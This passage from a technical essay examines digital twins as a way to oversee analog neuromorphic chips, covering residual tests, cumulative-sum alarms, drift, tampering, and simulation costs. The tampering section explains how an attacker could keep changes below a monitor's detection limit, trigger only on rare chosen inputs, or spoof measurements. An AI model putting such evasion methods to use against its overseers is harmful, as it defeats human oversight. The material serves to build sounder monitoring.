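With a gain of 0.9, the corrected twin agrees with the chip to within 0.03 millivolts, although its resting potential is still wrong by 5 millivolts. An engineer who looked only at the corrected values would think that the twin was excellent. The corrections reveal the error because they always go in the same direction. The potential covers about 4.9% of the distance to its resting value in one millisecond, so dividing the correction of 0.24 millivolts by 0.049 gives the resting potential's error of about 5 millivolts.

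The hidden error returns when the overseer experiments on the twin. If the overseer changes an input in the twin to see what would happen, the chip can't supply measurements to correct the twin, because the chip never received that input. The twin then runs uncorrected, and within a few time constants its potential is wrong by the full 5 millivolts. Good agreement under correction is therefore weak evidence that the twin predicts interventions well.

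Some filters, like the one in the motor neuron example, adjust the twin's parameters as well as its state. Such a filter would eventually adjust to the new resting potential, and the residuals would shrink to their old size. This makes the twin more accurate, but it can also hide a change that the overseer should have investigated, such as a weight that someone altered on purpose. The change would then show only in the history of the parameter estimates.

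Replay can also hide errors. If the twin resets each neuron whenever its counterpart on the chip spikes, the two spike trains will match even if the twin is inaccurate. The useful comparison is between the recorded spike time and the time the twin's neuron would have spiked without the reset.

An overseer should save the twin's prediction, the raw measurement, the residual before correction, the correction itself and every change to the parameters. Engineers can withhold some measurements from the filter that corrects the twin and use them to test it. If the filter uses voltages from 400 of 512 neurons, the other 112 can provide a fairer test, especially if engineers occasionally change which neurons they withhold.

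### Comparing residuals with the chip's own variation

A one-millivolt residual may indicate a problem on a quiet chip but be normal on a noisy one. Engineers can put residuals on a common scale by dividing them by the chip's trial-to-trial noise σ, which is the typical difference between two repeated runs divided by √2. If a twin correctly predicts the chip's average response, the scaled residuals z = r/σ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

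The baseline from repeated runs has to cover the same length of time as the prediction. Repeated runs of a BrainScaleS-2 neuron diverge over time, so a σ from the end of a run would be much too lenient for a twin corrected every millisecond. For such a twin, engineers could measure the spread of its residuals just after calibration, but they should first check that the twin meets the repeat baseline, because a poor twin's large residuals would make the test too lenient.

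Some fitted models would fail that check. Kaiser and colleagues ran the chip with many of the parameter sets they had inferred for a neuron, and most of the features they compared, such as firing rate and time to the first spike, varied considerably more than in repeated runs with the original parameters. A twin with one of these parameter sets could therefore have large residuals even before any drift.

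Small, lasting changes are easy to miss in any single residual. A cumulative-sum test adds them up. For each time window, it updates a running total:

S_new = max(0, S + z − k)

The test raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes S fall back towards 0 while the twin is valid, and engineers often set it to half the size of the change they want to detect. A second total with the opposite sign catches residuals that become too low.

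Suppose engineers compute one average residual per second, scale it so that its standard deviation is 1, and want to detect a shift of 0.5. With k = 0.25 and h = 24, a healthy twin causes a false alarm about every 27 days. After the shift, S rises by an average of 0.25 per second and reaches the limit in about a minute and a half. Testing each second separately, with a limit that gives the same false-alarm rate, would take more than two days on average to detect the shift.

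These figures assume that the noise in one second is independent of the noise in the next. Slow electronic noise can make several residuals in a row too high without any lasting change in the chip, so false alarms would be more frequent than the calculation predicts. It is safer to choose h from long recordings of a chip known to be healthy.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can raise too many false alarms to be useful if it runs often enough. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a test that runs on one-second windows with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 86 false alarms a day. Testing each of 512 neurons separately at the same rate would give about 44,000.

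If a real problem occurs once a month, an overseer with 86 false alarms a day would see about 2,600 false alarms for every real one. Operators would probably start to ignore them. A gradual change would also be hard to notice. A shift of half a standard deviation would raise the number of alarms from about 86 to 230 a day, but each would look like the others.

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the false-alarm rate to one in a million, or one every 12 days, if the windows are independent. A slow fluctuation that lasts several seconds can still cause a false alarm by triggering both. Longer windows and cumulative sums also help, but they delay the detection of a sudden fault. An overseer could run a cumulative sum to detect slow changes alongside a test with a very high limit to detect sudden, large ones.

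What happens after an alarm matters as much as the limit that triggers it. If every alarm stops the chip, even one false alarm a week may be too many for a product. The overseer can use a more sensitive test if an alarm first triggers an automatic check that takes a few seconds.

### Telling drift, learning, faults and tampering apart

A residual shows that the twin and the chip disagree, but different causes can produce the same residual. Suppose a neuron on the chip starts to spike earlier than the twin predicts. Under steady input, its spike times depend only on the ratio of input strength to threshold. A threshold that has drifted down by 10% therefore has the same effect as weights that have grown by 11%, whether through learning, a faulty circuit or an attacker.

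Additional probes can separate many of these cases:

| Cause | Typical sign | Useful probe |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Many circuits change together, and the change reverses | Read a thermometer and repeat a standard test |
| Drift | Slow change that differs between devices | Measure the parameters again with plasticity off |
| Learning | The stored weights have changed | Read the weights back and compare them with the log |
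| Hardware fault | Often a sudden change in one circuit | Move the neuron to another circuit |
| Tampering | Can resemble any of the others | Compare settings with a protected copy, and use unannounced test inputs |

A direct voltage measurement would distinguish the lower threshold from the stronger weights, because only the lower threshold would make the neuron spike at a lower potential. Müller and colleagues also measure voltage directly when they calibrate a neuron's time constant. They push the neuron away from its resting potential and fit a curve to the voltage as it returns. When the processors on the chip do the calibration, they can instead use the spike rate of a neuron that fires without input. This is faster, but the rate also depends on several potentials, so a change in the rate wouldn't show which parameter had changed.

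Moving a neuron to another circuit can help show why the twin and the chip disagree. This is possible because the network's logical neurons aren't tied to particular circuits, and the BrainScaleS-2 software can assign them automatically. If the disagreement stays with the old circuit, the hardware is probably at fault, but if it follows the neuron, the cause is more likely to be in the weights or settings. The twin needs calibrated values for the new circuit, or ordinary device mismatch will distort the result.

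Tampering is the hardest cause to rule out. An attacker who knows the cumulative-sum test can keep the average residual below the allowance k, so the total never builds up. The attacker could also make a change that affects only rare inputs of their choosing and leaves the residuals normal on all others. Unannounced test inputs make both strategies riskier, but they can't cover every input. And if the attacker controls the measurements, they can send the overseer whatever the twin predicts. An independent way to read the chip's settings and voltages would therefore be more useful than a more sensitive test on the same data.

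### Software that refuses an outdated twin

Fischer, Hariri and Otte (2026) built *CP2N2*, a software layer that decides whether a physical neural network is fit to use. One part handles requests, another communicates with the device, and a third, the twin plane, tracks how recent the device's data are, how far the device has drifted and whether its calibration and twin are still valid. A user can set a maximum age for the twin. Each measurement carries its time, source, uncertainty and period of validity, and CP2N2 ignores a user's claim that the data are fresh. It does not run if safety information is missing.

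The researchers tested five situations in which something had gone wrong, and the software responded as intended in each:

- When the preferred device had drifted too far, CP2N2 chose a healthier one.
- When a device failed during preparation, CP2N2 switched to another.
- When a simulated culture of living neurons had no human supervisor, it refused the request.
- When the twin of a chemical device was out of date, it refused again.
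- When required measurements were missing after a run, it rejected the result and used another device.

In a larger test, up to 32 programs competed for one device while the researchers added delays, lost messages, interrupted connections or outdated measurements. Of the 945 requests, 189 came with outdated measurements, and CP2N2 rejected all 189. For the three local devices, the checks added less than half a millisecond per run on average.

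However, all of the devices were simulated, so the results show that the software acts on a drift score or an expiry time, but not that the score would rise when a real chip drifted. Residual tests address that harder problem. Fischer and colleagues also exclude false measurements and compromised firmware from the threats they consider, so an attacker who could make a drifting chip report a low drift score would get past CP2N2.

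The design is still useful for oversight because it makes refusal the default. If a cable fails and the residuals stop arriving, a system that stops only when an alarm is raised will keep running as if the twin were valid. But CP2N2 would stop accepting requests once the last measurement became too old.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the twin

An inaccurate twin can still be used to get a reliable result. *Neuromorphic Split Computing with Wake-Up Radios* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a wireless system in which a spiking network at a sensor sends signals to another at a receiver, which classifies handwritten digits. To save energy, the receiver's main radio sleeps until a small second radio detects a wake-up signal. The system has three thresholds. The first is for a cumulative-sum detector, which detects when relevant input reaches the sensor. The second determines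 when the receiver wakes up, and the third determines how many digits the receiver includes in its answer. An answer counts as wrong if it doesn't include the true digit.

The method has two stages. First, a digital twin tries many combinations of thresholds, picks out those with the best balance between errors and costs, and ranks them by their predicted error rate. Then the real system tests the combinations in that order and stops at the first one that fails. A combination passes if its measured error rate is no higher than

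α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate, δ is the accepted risk that the conclusion is wrong, and n is the number of test examples. With α = 20%, δ = 5% and the study's 6,000 examples, the limit is 18.4%. With only 100 examples it would be 7.8%, because a low error rate in a small sample is more likely to be due to chance. Among the combinations that pass, the method chooses the one with the lowest combined energy use and answer size.

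The guarantee holds however bad the twin is, because the twin is used only to select combinations, which are then tested on the real system. A bad twin does make the result less useful. In the experiments, a mismatched twin led to higher energy use, and a twin with a simpler model of the radio signal's paths led to longer lists of digits. If even the first combination fails, the system keeps its main radio off and lists all ten digits, which always includes the correct one but gives the user no information.

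The guarantee depends entirely on the examples that engineers run on the real system. These must be correctly labeled, independent of each other, drawn from the same distribution as later inputs, and separate from the examples used with the twin. In this study, the "real" radio channel was itself a simulation, partly based on tracing signals through a street with cars, so the method still needs a test on hardware.

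A fast chip would run the examples quickly. BrainScaleS-2 needs 60 microseconds per example for the small task of Spilger and colleagues, so 6,000 examples would take 0.36 seconds plus readout time. Getting labels may be much harder, especially for rare and dangerous behavior. To show with the same formula that a failure rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 1.5 million examples without a failure. A more precise formula for tests without failures reduces this to about 3,000, which is still a lot if an expert has to judge each one.

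An overseer could divide the work the same way, using the twin to search for suspicious cases and the chip to confirm them. But the guarantee covers only the measured error rate, not the accuracy of the twin's weights or potentials, and it no longer holds if the chip drifts or learns after the test.

### When a twin's validity expires

A twin should come with a statement of what it is valid for, based on the four-part definition of faithfulness. Its validity then ends as soon as any of the following happens:

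- The predicted drift since the last calibration uses up the tolerance.
- The residuals before correction fail their test, and a quick probe doesn't show the alarm to be false.
- The corrections imply that a parameter has moved by more than the tolerance, even if the corrected twin still agrees with the chip.
- Something happens that the twin can't follow, such as an unlogged weight change or a temperature outside the calibrated range.
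- Measurements are missing or too old. For a twin of a chaotic network, the limit is the prediction horizon.
- The chip receives inputs outside the range for which engineers tested the twin.

In the example with the shifted resting potential, the twin would no longer be valid under the third condition if the tolerance were one millivolt, even though its error after correction was only 0.03 millivolts.

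Corrections must not extend a twin's validity. To renew it, engineers have to remeasure the relevant parameters and then test the twin on data not used in the update. This needn't take long on BrainScaleS-2, since Müller and colleagues report that fully calibrating simple spiking neurons takes a few minutes from the host computer, or about half a minute with the on-chip processors. If a fault or tampering might have caused a mismatch between the twin and the hardware, the overseer should find the cause before recalibrating, because recalibration could erase the evidence.

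When the twin expires, it may already have been wrong during the last few inspections, because an alarm comes some time after the change that caused it. The change probably began around the last time the cumulative sum S was at 0, so the overseer should repeat any inspection made since then. If the alarm came from missing measurements, the safe choice is to repeat every inspection made since the last measurement that passed.

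## What findings about the twin show about the chip

A valid twin can still mislead an overseer, because different findings need different kinds of agreement between the twin and the chip. The finding that a neuron responds to faces can be true of the chip even if the twin's spike times are slightly off. But the finding that a lock never opens without a valid code can be false if the twin gives the wrong answer for just 0.01% of codes.

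### What each kind of finding needs

| Finding about the twin | What has to match before it applies to the chip |
|---|---|
| This neuron encodes that feature | How much each neuron fires for each input, and also when, if the network uses spike timing |
| This pathway causes that output | The effect of silencing or changing the pathway |
| This behavior is rare | How often it occurs, given realistic inputs and noise |
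| This behavior never occurs | The output on every possible input, for as long as the chip is in use |

Saying that a neuron "encodes" faces can mean that it carries information about faces or that the network uses that information. A neuron that fires whenever the input contains a face carries the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. Whether the network uses it is a causal question. In the earlier example of two neurons that always fire together, the twin correctly shows what both neurons respond to but is wrong about which one drives the output.

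Even the first kind of finding can require a twin to do more than match the chip well on average. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) analyzes a spiking image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The researchers showed it 10,000 images, each for four time steps, and looked for groups of neurons in one layer whose spikes correlated with those of a given neuron in the next layer. The more neurons in a group fired together, the more likely that next-layer neuron was to fire. But the groups reliably indicated what was in the image only in the rare moments when unusually many of their neurons fired at once. If such moments make up 2% of the time steps, a twin could match the chip on the other 98% and still miss most of the information an overseer is looking for.

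That network ran only in software, and the groups are based on correlations, not on tests of cause and effect, which the researchers plan to add. Until then, the method can help identify which neurons to investigate in a twin, but it can't show what silencing them would do.

### Why "never occurs" needs the most

Suppose a chip controls a lock, which opens whenever a certain neuron spikes. The neuron rests at −65 millivolts and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. In the twin, its threshold is −50 millivolts, and the invalid code that comes closest to triggering a spike holds the neuron at −50.2 millivolts. The twin's neuron therefore never spikes for an invalid code, and the overseer concludes that the lock is safe.

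On the chip, the threshold is −50.3 millivolts. The same code makes the neuron spike after 20 · ln(14.8/0.1) ≈ 100 milliseconds, and the lock opens. The twin's error is 0.3 millivolts, or 2% of the distance from rest to threshold. If one invalid code in 10,000 opens the lock, testing 5,000 random codes on the chip would miss the problem 61% of the time.

A small average error can't rule this out, because the error can still be large on the few inputs that bring the neuron close to its threshold. The overseer needs a safety margin in the twin that exceeds the largest possible error on any input. In this example, the margin was 0.2 millivolts and the error was 0.3 millivolts.

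With noise, even a large margin only makes a spike unlikely. If Gaussian noise in the input current makes the potential fluctuate with a standard deviation σ, and the average potential is k · σ below the threshold, the neuron spikes by accident after an average of roughly

T = τ · (√(2π)/k) · exp(k²/2)

With σ at 0.5 millivolts, a margin of 2 millivolts gives 37 seconds, 3 millivolts gives six days, and 4 millivolts gives about 16,000 years. If the twin's threshold is one millivolt too high, an overseer could calculate 16,000 years when the true time is six days. On the accelerated circuits of BrainScaleS-2, six days would become nine minutes.

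So "never" in practice means "rarely enough", and the overseer has to know both the margin and the noise accurately. Searching the twin for suspicious codes and trying them on the chip can find a danger but can't rule one out, because the twin may be wrong about which codes are worst.

### A circuit that used physics outside its design

In the lock example, the twin has the right equation but a slightly wrong number. The problem is harder when the chip computes with a physical effect that the twin doesn't include.

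Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes such a case. He used a genetic algorithm to design an FPGA circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. It started with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and made the next generation from altered copies and combinations of the better ones. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock. Each cell reacts within about five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, or 200,000 times as long.

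After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson fixed the outputs of more and more cells at constant values, as long as this didn't make the circuit worse. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection that could affect the circuit's output. Fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although the cell's output wasn't connected to anything. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

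A twin based on the chip's configuration would include every cell and wire, and an overseer using it would conclude that the unconnected cells had no effect. Later simulations with many different delays and stray capacitances never reproduced the working circuit, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. Measurements showed that the circuit was inactive while its input was high, yet it somehow responded to how long that period had lasted.

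The circuit also depended on its location and temperature. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It worked at the temperatures in which it had evolved, within about five degrees of 31 °C, but its output became unsteady at 23.5 and 43 °C.

The FPGA was designed as a digital chip, so the experiment also shows that a supposedly exact twin can fail to match its chip. A digital chip behaves like its logical description only if its circuits follow certain design rules, such as letting signals settle before the next step. Thompson deliberately let evolution produce circuits that broke those rules. Ordinary training on a neuromorphic chip can change much less, since it usually adjusts weights and can't rewire the circuits. But training that measures success on the real chip can still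 produce weights that depend on that chip's peculiarities.

### Training with the chip in the loop

Engineers often train analog chips in this way, because a network trained in software usually works less well on the hardware. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, trained a small network on the first BrainScaleS system to recognize five handwritten digits. They first trained it in software and copied the weights to the chip. Then they repeated three steps:

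1. The chip processed a batch of images while they recorded how often each neuron fired.
2. A computer treated these firing rates as if they came from the software network and calculated how to change the weights.
3. They loaded the new weights onto the chip.

The network got 97% of the digits right in software, 72% after transfer to the chip, and 95% after a few dozen rounds of further training. Those rounds changed the weights only slightly, so someone comparing the weights from before and after would see almost the same network, even though the earlier version makes more than five times as many mistakes on the chip.

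The software model in step 2 was very rough. It didn't use spikes and had no information about the exact parameters of the chip's neurons. Later methods use more realistic models, and some need less data from the chip. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* uses recorded spikes and voltages, while the methods of Göltz and colleagues and of Pehle, Blessing and colleagues (*Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2023) can work from spike times alone. Pehle and colleagues trained a network on BrainScaleS-2 to 96.1% accuracy on the yin-yang task, compared with 97.9% in simulation. They also tested how well their method calculates the effect of a weight on a neuron's spike time. The average over 50 neuron circuits agreed well with theory, but an overseer would need the right value for each circuit.

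As with physics-aware training, success is therefore weak evidence that the software model would make a good twin.

### Weights that suit only one chip

*Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) tested directly whether learned weights depend on the individual circuits. A BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The ball could be in any of 32 columns, and the neuron that spiked most often determined where the paddle moved. The chip changed its own weights according to spike timing and how well the paddle was aimed.

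After training, the researchers switched learning off and found that the network aimed well enough to catch the ball in 85% of the columns. They then kept the same weights but randomly reassigned the neurons to the physical circuits. Performance fell to 47%. After 50,000 more rounds of learning, it recovered to 81%.

This was because some neurons spike more easily than others. For each neuron, the researchers measured the smallest weight that could make it spike in response to the game's input. Learning had pushed the weights for bad moves below this limit, so the neurons that were harder to excite kept higher weights (correlation 0.76). For example, a weight of 20 makes a neuron spike if it needs at least 15, but not if it needs at least 25. Without information about the circuit, an overseer who sees a weight of 20 can't tell whether it will make the neuron spike.

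The network also used the chip's noise to learn. Random variation made it try different moves, some of which were better. A simulation without noise never did better than chance at Pong, but it learned the game once the researchers added noise. An overseer with a noise-free twin would therefore have concluded that the chip could never learn the game.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Overcomes Stumbling Block on Brain-Inspired Hardware*, the engineer Charlotte Frenkel says that training with the chip in the loop can probably exploit the variation between circuits as well as compensate for it. This is good for performance, but it could complicate oversight, because the differences between circuits may be part of how the network works.

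### Can a chip-specific twin include the differences?

Engineers could measure the differences and put them into the twin. This should work for the Pong network if they measure how easily each neuron spikes and how noisy it is, which is manageable with only 32 neurons.

Engineers may attribute a difference to the wrong parameter. Pfeil and colleagues calibrated the Spikey chip by adjusting each neuron's leak until all neurons fired at about the same rate under a steady input. This reduced the variation in firing rates from 35.1 to 0.9 spikes per second. But the neurons also differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust individually, and the leak settings partly made up for those differences, so neurons with quite different parameters could fire at the same rate.

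The same can happen in a twin. Suppose a chip's neuron has a threshold 16 millivolts above rest and a time constant of 17.2 milliseconds, while the twin's values are 15 millivolts and 20 milliseconds. With an input that would bring the potential to 20 millivolts above rest, both spike every 28 milliseconds. But with an input that would bring it to 15.5 millivolts, the twin spikes every 69 milliseconds and the chip never does. Calibrating with several input strengths would reveal the error.

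Engineers could test whether a twin includes the right differences between neurons by repeating the Pong experiment on it. They would load the chip's trained weights into the twin without further training, and performance should be about 85%. Then they would shuffle the measured differences among the twin's neurons, and performance should fall to about 47%. If the shuffle hardly changes performance, the twin is in effect a population model. If performance is poor even before the shuffle, something important in the twin is missing or wrong. Nobody appears to have published this test.

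The reply fails for Thompson's circuit, because a twin can include only the effects that someone has thought of. More precise measurements of each cell's delay wouldn't reveal an influence that travels through the power supply. Pehle and colleagues hope to learn the equations that describe a chip's behavior from measurements instead of assuming a particular model. This might capture some unexpected effects, but a learned model can fit the measurements and still have the wrong rules, as the Hodgkin–Huxley experiment showed.

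### Making the same change to the chip and the twin

The most direct way to test a causal finding is to make the same change to both systems and compare the effects. The quantity to compare is

mismatch = (twin after − twin before) − (chip after − chip before)

Subtracting the values from before the change removes any constant difference between the twin and the chip. A twin whose firing rate is always two spikes per second too high can still correctly predict the effect of silencing a neuron.

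Noise determines how many runs the test needs. Suppose the twin predicts that silencing a neuron will lower an output by 4 spikes per second, and the chip's output varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second. With 50 runs before the change and 50 after, the typical error in the measured effect is 5 · √(2/50) = 1 spike per second, so an effect of 4 should be easy to see. On BrainScaleS-2, with one second of biological time per run, silencing each of the 512 neurons in turn would take about 26 seconds of running time, and silencing every pair would take about two hours. Setting up the runs and reading out the data would add much more time.

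Silencing neurons in pairs or larger groups can matter because networks often have spare capacity. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) reports that a spiking network for solving equations kept its overall accuracy until the share of silenced neurons passed a limit, which was higher when more neurons worked on each point of the solution. With half the neurons silenced, the errors were concentrated at a few points that had lost too many neurons by chance. If silencing one neuron in such a network affects accuracy in neither the chip nor the twin, that agreement is weak evidence that the twin is right. A better test would compare smaller effects, such as changes in the firing of the neurons that receive the silenced neuron's spikes.

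Thompson had a similar problem. Fixing some cells had too small an effect for the automatic test to detect, but the effects became noticeable once he had fixed several of them. A twin based on the wiring would also predict that fixing his unconnected cells changes nothing, and fixing them on the chip would show that this is wrong, even if no one knew the physical cause.

Silencing a neuron is a drastic change, and a twin may predict its effect correctly for the wrong reasons. Shifting the neuron's threshold by one millivolt is a more sensitive test because the effect depends on how close the neuron was to spiking. Engineers should test both kinds of change, and leave some changes out of the calibration so that the twin isn't tuned to fit them.

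No published study appears to have compared the effects of silencing the same neurons on a neuromorphic chip and in its twin. The closest example is the Spikey experiment, in which Pfeil and colleagues changed the feedback in the whole network. They replayed the recorded spikes to the disconnected neurons, either at the original times or at random ones. With random timing, each neuron still received the same number of spikes, but the power of slow fluctuations in the network's total activity increased about 100-fold.

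In a second experiment, the researchers undid part of the calibration, which made the neurons differ more from each other. With the feedback intact, this increased the correlations between neurons on the chip, and widening the spread of thresholds did the same in simulation. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in both experiments, but it was a population model, so it couldn't predict the effect on any particular neuron.

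### Understanding a perfect twin

Even a twin that passed all these tests would only give the overseer a network to study. Researchers already have this kind of access to ordinary neural networks, and they disagree about how much they can learn from it.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. If spiking networks turn out to be similar, an overseer could learn a lot by looking at single neurons in a twin. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the work in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers it important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

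Other methods look for features spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes a network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activity can be divided into features in more than one way. Two overseers could therefore study the same perfect twin and give different accounts of how it works.

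One leading team, at Google DeepMind, has also lowered its ambitions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely, towards methods it can test on specific safety problems. A perfect twin would give the overseer of an analog chip the same access that such teams already have to their models, but far fewer tools exist for spiking networks.

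## The cost of a twin and the other ways to oversee the hardware

A faithful twin may still take too much time and energy to run. Engineers build analog chips because physical processes can do some computations faster, and with less energy, than arithmetic can. A detailed simulation has to do the arithmetic, so running one alongside the chip all the time gives up that advantage. Wright and colleagues note that processes that take nanoseconds and nanojoules often take seconds and joules to simulate, a billion times as much of each.

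They caution that this comparison overstates a device's advantage in machine learning, presumably because a GPU can do the same task without imitating the device. But an overseer's twin must imitate the device, so the comparison is fair for oversight.

### Measured simulation times

The most detailed simulations can realistically be a billion times slower than the hardware. *LASANA* (Ho, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of 138 analog spiking neurons with a program that solves the equations of the circuit's individual components. The circuit would need 500 nanoseconds to recognize a handwritten digit. The simulated test took 2,404 hours, or about 100 days. If the test used the standard 10,000 images, the circuit would have finished it in five milliseconds.

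A twin that uses only the neuron equations needs far less time. Wunderlich and colleagues trained their BrainScaleS-2 prototype to play Pong with 32 neurons and compared it with a simulation on one core of a desktop processor. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* compares chips running a fruit-fly brain model with the Brian 2 simulator.

| Network | Time on the chip | Time in simulation | Slowdown |
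|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, without learning | 0.22 ms | 1.2 ms (4.3 ms with noise) | 5 (20 with noise) |
| Pong, with learning | 0.4 ms | about 50 ms | 125 |
| Fly brain, few neurons active | 54 ms | 4.4 s | 82 |
| Fly brain, 40 spikes per second per neuron | 5.8 s | 14 s | 2.4 |
| 138 neurons, circuit simulation | 5 ms | 2,404 hours | 1.7 billion |

Learning accounts for most of the slowdown in Pong, partly because the researchers hadn't optimized the learning code. A twin that copies its weights from a log would avoid most of this work. In the fly brain model, the chips did less work when there were fewer spikes, but the Brian simulator's running time hardly changed. A twin therefore needs the most computation relative to its chip when there are few spikes.

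The energy gap for Pong was larger than the gap in time. Each round of the game took the chip about 23 microjoules, including learning, while simulating the network alone took at least 29 millijoules, over 1,000 times as much. A twin that kept up with the chip would draw at least 72 watts to oversee a chip that draws 0.057. (The chip's figure leaves out the supporting electronics on its board.)

For larger networks, the best measurements come from a standard benchmark, a model of one square millimeter of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In October 2026, *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* reported a record speed of 22.7 times biological real time, using four Graphcore machine-learning processors. With eight processors, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time. BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times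 faster than biology whatever the size of the network, so even the record simulation would be 44 times too slow to keep up with it. This comparison is hypothetical because the model would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

Simulations are catching up with analog hardware. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), the time and energy needed to simulate this model have fallen by a factor of 100 since 2014. The record simulation used 13 nanojoules to deliver one spike through one synapse. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller version of the model, with 7,712 neurons, on the first BrainScaleS system and estimated that each delivery used less than 12 nanojoules.

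That comparison favors the simulation, because the simulation's figure covers only the four processors, while the BrainScaleS figure assumes the maximum power of the whole system. The analog wafer also uses manufacturing technology from 1999. Still, a twin of a large network may not need 1,000 times the energy of the chip. Speed is a bigger problem, since the wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biology.

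A twin of today's analog hardware would need little power in absolute terms. The system of 24 BrainScaleS-2 chips that Ilmberger and Schemmel describe has about 3 million synapses. At 13 nanojoules per synaptic event and the benchmark's average of about three spikes per second per neuron, a twin that kept up with the whole system would draw about 130 watts. A laboratory can easily supply that, but a battery-powered sensor can't, and sending all the sensor's spikes to a twin elsewhere might use more energy than its chip does.

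### Ways to make a twin cheaper

The simplest way to save energy is to run the twin only part of the time. If the twin uses 1,000 times the chip's power, checking one random second in every 1,000 only doubles the total energy. The overseer would then usually inspect a lasting change, such as a damaged neuron, within about 17 minutes. But it would miss a single brief event 99.9% of the time, and the event would have to happen about 3,000 times to give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The schedule also has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could wait for the gaps.

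Recording the spikes and replaying them later avoids these gaps if the record is complete. It also removes the limit on speed. An error in the starting potential soon fades in a replay, so 44 copies of the simulator could each work on a different stretch of the recording. A single copy would take about a day to replay half an hour of the chip's work. At the highest rate that Müller and colleagues could record, a BrainScaleS-2 chip would produce about eight terabytes a day, assuming eight bytes per spike. The main drawback is that the overseer learns of a problem only after it has happened.

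An overseer could also simulate only the part of the network that matters most. In *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Arnold, Spilger and colleagues (2024) split networks too big for one BrainScaleS-2 chip and ran the pieces one after another. This works only if the largest group of neurons connected in loops fits on the chip. A free-running twin has a similar restriction because it can't leave out part of a loop.

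In a replay, recorded spikes can stand in for the neurons that aren't simulated, so the overseer can simulate any part of the network. But the recorded spikes don't change when the overseer silences a simulated neuron, so the twin misses any effect that would have passed through the rest of the network and back into the simulated part.

A learned model can replace the detailed equations. Ho and colleagues trained small neural networks on short circuit simulations to predict each neuron's next state and output. The digit test then took 1.82 hours instead of 2,404, with almost the same accuracy (95.63% instead of 95.65%). For individual neurons, 99.3% of the spike predictions were right. That accuracy fell by about 0.4% when the model relied on its own earlier predictions, but the errors didn't keep growing over 100 steps. That test used a single layer, so it doesn't show what would happen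 in a network with feedback.

The model was still about a million times slower than the circuit. It also learned only from simulations and doesn't yet include device mismatch, so it isn't a twin of any specific chip.

Ho and colleagues' model of a memory array recognized 97.61% of digits, while the circuit simulation it imitated recognized only 95.86%. This higher accuracy is an error in a twin, because it means the twin recognizes some digits that the circuit gets wrong. BrainScaleS-2's software includes an even simpler simulation for ordinary neural networks. According to Müller and colleagues, it treats the multiplications as exactly linear and can add noise and random fixed errors, which makes it a population model.

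Using one twin for many chips spreads the cost of building it. It doesn't reduce the computation per chip if every chip gets different inputs, because the twin has to process each chip's inputs separately. Sharing works best for exact digital chips that run the same network. For analog chips, Wunderlich and colleagues found that settings tuned on one prototype also worked on two others, as long as each chip learned its own weights. A shared twin of analog chips would therefore be a population model, useful for judging the design but not for explaining a particular chip's weights.

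### Overseeing the chip without a twin

Probes built into a chip measure the chip itself, so the overseer doesn't have to check whether a simulation is faithful. But measuring can slow the chip or capture too little. The fruit-fly researchers turned off Loihi 2's spike counters when measuring speed, because the counters forced the network to wait for a slower processor. They mention a newer method that sends spikes out without this delay, but it wasn't generally available in 2025. Schmidt and colleagues recorded only 30 neurons when firing rates were high, because the connections off the wafer couldn't carry more data.

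Probes also can't show what would have happened if a neuron had been silent. They are most useful when the overseer knows in advance what to watch, such as the neuron that opens a lock.

A behavioral test that covers one second of biological time takes a millisecond on BrainScaleS-2, so 3.6 million tests fit in an hour. If none of them fails, the failure rate is probably below one in a million for inputs like those tested. Testing is much slower if the settings change between tests. Müller and colleagues give about 100 milliseconds for a complete reconfiguration, which would allow only about 36,000 tests an hour.

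Running the chip can also reveal its long-term behavior sooner than a twin could. Schmidt and colleagues ran their cortex model through more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes and found that its firing rates stayed stable. A simulation running at 22.7 times real time would need 16 days. Their network had fixed weights, but a chip that learns may behave differently after the test, and the test itself may change it.

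Another option is a digital chip that software can reproduce exactly. This gives up the analog circuits' speed, but the chip may still outperform ordinary computers. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 performed each simulation step 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or GPU. The advantage shrank once the researchers included the time and energy for loading data, which made up most of the total in their short runs.

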